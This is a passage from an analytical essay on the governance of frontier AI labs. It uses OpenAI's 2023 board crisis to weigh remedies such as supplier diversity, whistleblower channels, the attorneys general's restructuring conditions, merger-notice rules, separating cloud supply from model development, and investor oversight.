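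New suppliers can also become investors. When Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity in November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Anthropic became less dependent on Amazon and Google but gained two more large shareholders with their own interests.

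Marciniak recommends interoperability standards, which let different companies' systems work together, so that customers can switch between them more easily. He also wants public research capacity, which could let universities test claims about AI without relying on the companies they study. This would help independent researchers more than frontier labs, whose needs are far larger.

A second supplier of computing power would have given OpenAI's directors more confidence in 2023 that the company could continue without Microsoft. But it would have done little to counter Microsoft's job offers to OpenAI's staff, because the extra computers would have been of limited use without people to run them.

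### Employees' equity and concerns

In 2023, OpenAI's employees stood to lose the chance to sell their shares in a large sale if Altman did not return. A lab could make its employees' wealth less dependent on one leader by holding smaller share sales on fixed dates and barring buyers from withdrawing over a change of chief executive.

In the earlier example, staying was worth only 1 to an employee if most colleagues left. If previous share sales had given employees enough cash to raise this to 4, an employee with a matching offer worth 8 would leave only if a mass exit seemed at least 33% likely, compared with 22% before. Such sales might have made OpenAI's staff slower to revolt, but would not have affected those who followed Altman out of loyalty.

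Investors would probably pay less for shares if they had to buy them regardless of who led the company. Employees might also leave sooner once they had been paid. If investors consider a leader essential, the value of the shares will still depend partly on that leader, whatever the contract says. Anthropic's listing is a partial test, because its employees no longer depend on occasional private sales, but the market price can still fall if a founder leaves.

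Employees also need a safe way to tell directors about problems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company.

Protection of this kind might have produced better evidence in 2023, when Sutskever feared a leak and had not checked some of Murati's claims. An earlier complaint through a protected channel would have given the directors time to investigate and reasons they could explain to the staff. But Murati said her complaints were about management, so a channel limited to catastrophic risks might not have covered them. A broader channel would bring in more useful complaints, but also more mistaken or malicious ones that the board would have to investigate.

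### The attorneys general's conditions

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's restructuring in October 2024. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, in this case all of humanity.

OpenAI originally planned to remove the nonprofit from oversight of the business. It changed the plan after Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both then agreed not to object to the restructuring, in return for commitments that included the following:

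- On safety and security, directors of the public benefit corporation must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if it passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the corporation, but he can attend all its board meetings.
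- The corporation needs the nonprofit's written approval before selling material assets or, with some exceptions, creating shares that carry votes in board elections.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its right to appoint directors.

California can enforce its agreement in court, and OpenAI cannot end it without the state's consent. The nonprofit must also pay reasonable costs if the attorney general hires experts to review a change that requires notice, so officials can get technical advice that their own office may lack.

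Critics disagree about how much these promises are worth. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organise a campaign against the restructuring, considered the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

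Altman's dismissal is a possible counterexample, since the nonprofit's directors acted against the wishes of the people running the company. But they reversed the decision within days, which supports Weissman's doubt that their control works in practice.

Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of them, including Kolter, served only on the nonprofit's board. Otherwise, the same person might approve a product as a director of the corporation and then review it for the nonprofit. Even with two directors serving only the nonprofit, people who sit on both boards would probably be a majority of the nonprofit's board.

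The conditions would have done little to prevent Altman's return. In 2023, the nonprofit already had the right to choose the board and a duty to put its mission before investors. None of the conditions stops an investor from hiring the staff, using its licence or withdrawing its computing power. If Kolter's committee blocked a model today and most of the researchers threatened to leave, its members would face much the same choice as the directors did in 2023.

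The duty to give notice might have slowed events slightly. California's 21-day rule does not cover rehiring a chief executive, but Delaware also requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which could include replacing most of the board. If so, the states would have had a chance to ask why the directors were leaving. But a delay could keep a weak board in office while the company loses its staff, or an elected official could use the review for political purposes.

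### Notice of hire-and-license deals

In February 2026, several American senators wrote to the FTC and the Department of Justice that hire-and-license deals "function as de facto mergers", as quoted by Mondaq. The FTC has considered issuing guidance, and the European Commission has encouraged member states to refer such deals to it. None of these steps requires companies to give notice before a deal closes.

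A new rule could require notice whenever a company licenses a start-up's technology and hires more than half of its technical staff. It might apply to deals worth more than $133.9 million, the ordinary US threshold for merger notices in 2026. The companies would then have to wait, normally for 30 days, while officials decided whether to investigate.

A rule covering only new contracts would not have applied to Microsoft's 2023 hiring plan, because Microsoft already had its licence and OpenAI had not agreed to the hiring. The rule would have to count earlier licences and cover offers made without the lab's consent. It could then have given OpenAI's directors a month to explain themselves, negotiate with employees or look for another partner.

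A rule that broad would also make employees wait before taking new jobs, even if their old company was failing. Mondaq's article suggests that companies ask for clear rules that distinguish beneficial job moves from deals that harm competition. That distinction is hard to draw in a case like OpenAI's, where hundreds of people may each have good reasons to leave but their combined departure could transfer a whole business to a competitor.

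### Disclosure of partnership terms

Labs could be required to publish the terms that affect control, such as consent rights, consultation rights, exclusivity and what happens to the licence if the lab fails. FTC staff studied the cloud partnerships partly because public information had left gaps in their understanding, and even their published findings left out many details.

Marciniak argues more generally for transparency about the infrastructure and systems that people depend on. Anthropic's listing has provided some of this transparency, because the company had to describe its share classes and largest computing commitments to potential investors. Labs that stay private do not have to publish similar information.

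Publishing the terms of OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft might have helped regulators notice Microsoft's influence before their time to review it ran out, and employees could have judged the nonprofit's independence before joining. Publication would probably not have changed the directors' decision in November 2023, since they could presumably read the contracts already. The main drawback is the loss of commercial secrets, but a lab could publish the terms that concern control without its prices or technical plans.

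### Separating cloud supply from model development

A more drastic remedy would stop companies that sell large amounts of computing from also developing frontier models. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed separating layers of the AI industry to prevent conflicts of interest. The FTC staff did not recommend such a separation, but they described one of those conflicts. Cloud companies can learn about a lab's models, development methods, customers and revenue through the partnerships, and may be able to use the information to build competing products.

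Banning Microsoft from frontier development would have changed its position in 2023 more than any rule about board seats. Microsoft could have supplied OpenAI's computers but could not have employed OpenAI's researchers to continue the same work. OpenAI's directors might still have lost the staff to another company, but not to one with Microsoft's licence and computers.

The remedy would require a major reorganisation of the industry. Google and Amazon both develop models and sell computing, and Google would have to give up one of these businesses or divide itself. Some benefits of combining them, such as designing chips and models together, would disappear. Labs might also lose funding, because a cloud company would have less reason to invest in a lab if it could not use the lab's technology in its own models. Microsoft might have invested less in OpenAI under such a rule.

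Separation could also leave a powerful supplier in place. A cloud company that made no models could still withhold computers or demand a higher price. Separation would need to come with a duty to treat customers fairly, or with enough competing suppliers for a lab to switch.

### Safety rules that follow the technology

OpenAI's directors had a stronger reason to give in because Microsoft was outside the nonprofit's control. Public safety rules could apply to any company that trains a powerful model, so that employees could not escape them by changing employers. California's 2025 law partly works this way, because its duties depend on how much computing was used to train a model. A large developer must publish how it manages catastrophic risks whether or not a nonprofit controls it.

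Rules like these would not necessarily make a board more willing to hold out. Suppose that, for OpenAI's directors, the rules raised the value of taking Altman back from 5 to 7 and the value of losing the staff to Microsoft from 2 to 5. If q is again the chance of a mass exit, holding out would be worth 10 − 5q. The directors would give in when q was above 60%, almost the same point as before, though their worst result would be 5 instead of 2.

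External rules would therefore protect the public mainly by making safety depend less on which board wins. To do this well, they would have to cover more than published plans and give officials the power to inspect any company's models, and perhaps to delay their release. Anthropic has voluntarily accepted embedded evaluators, outsiders who assess its work from inside the company, but that arrangement doesn't bind another company that hires its researchers.

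Public officials can also make mistakes. The American government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix or withdraw Fable 5, which left little time to test whether a fix worked. A law with published standards and a right of appeal would reduce the risk of such mistakes, though it would take longer to use in an emergency.

### The case for investor influence

All of these remedies assume that weakening an investor's influence is desirable. Fried and Reiter (2026) take the opposite view in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They argue that "self-appointed mission guardians", their term for people who can override investors to protect a company's mission, can hurt investors and defeat their own mission when they face too few constraints.

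One comparison is with Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, the directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Seven American states then withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever, and its market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months, although other events may have contributed.

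Unilever overrode the directors in 2022 and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream there and in territories Israel controls. The directors had wanted to end those sales. Unilever later separated its ice cream business from the rest of the company.

Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors got a similar result. They thought Altman could not be trusted to run a safe company, but he is still in charge, while several leading researchers and the directors who cared most about safety have left. An investor with the power to stop the directors from dismissing Altman might have prevented this. The directors had also prepared badly and explained little, so it is reasonable to argue that somebody should have been able to correct them.

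Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure because a supermajority of investors can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. Fried calls this power a "kill switch" and expects that investors won't need to use it, because trustees will back down if investors strongly object. But he made this argument before Anthropic published its listing documents. If the founders' 50.1% counts in such a vote, outside investors can no longer end the trust and remove its directors by themselves.

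The guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI failed partly because a large company was able to defeat them. Their failures show that guardians should know the limits of their power before they act, but not that these guardians' original decisions were wrong or that an investor would have made better ones. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, an independent review later found that the OpenAI board dismissed the chief executive after a breakdown in trust between them. That is a serious problem, even if the board handled it poorly.

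Microsoft was also badly placed to judge whether OpenAI's board had made a mistake, because it planned its response without knowing the directors' reasons and mainly wanted to protect its own products. Its hiring offer might have worked just as well against directors who had found serious misconduct but could not yet publish the evidence.

A formal vote by investors would be a better check on the directors than a sudden offer to hire the staff. The company could require the directors to explain their decision to investors in confidence, let other shareholders take part and set the necessary majority in advance. It could also require any investor with a competing business to abstain. Such a vote would preserve much of what Fried and Reiter value in investor oversight, but it would also give investors a legal power that OpenAI's founders had deliberately withheld. Investors could use that power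 to overturn necessary safety decisions as well as careless ones.
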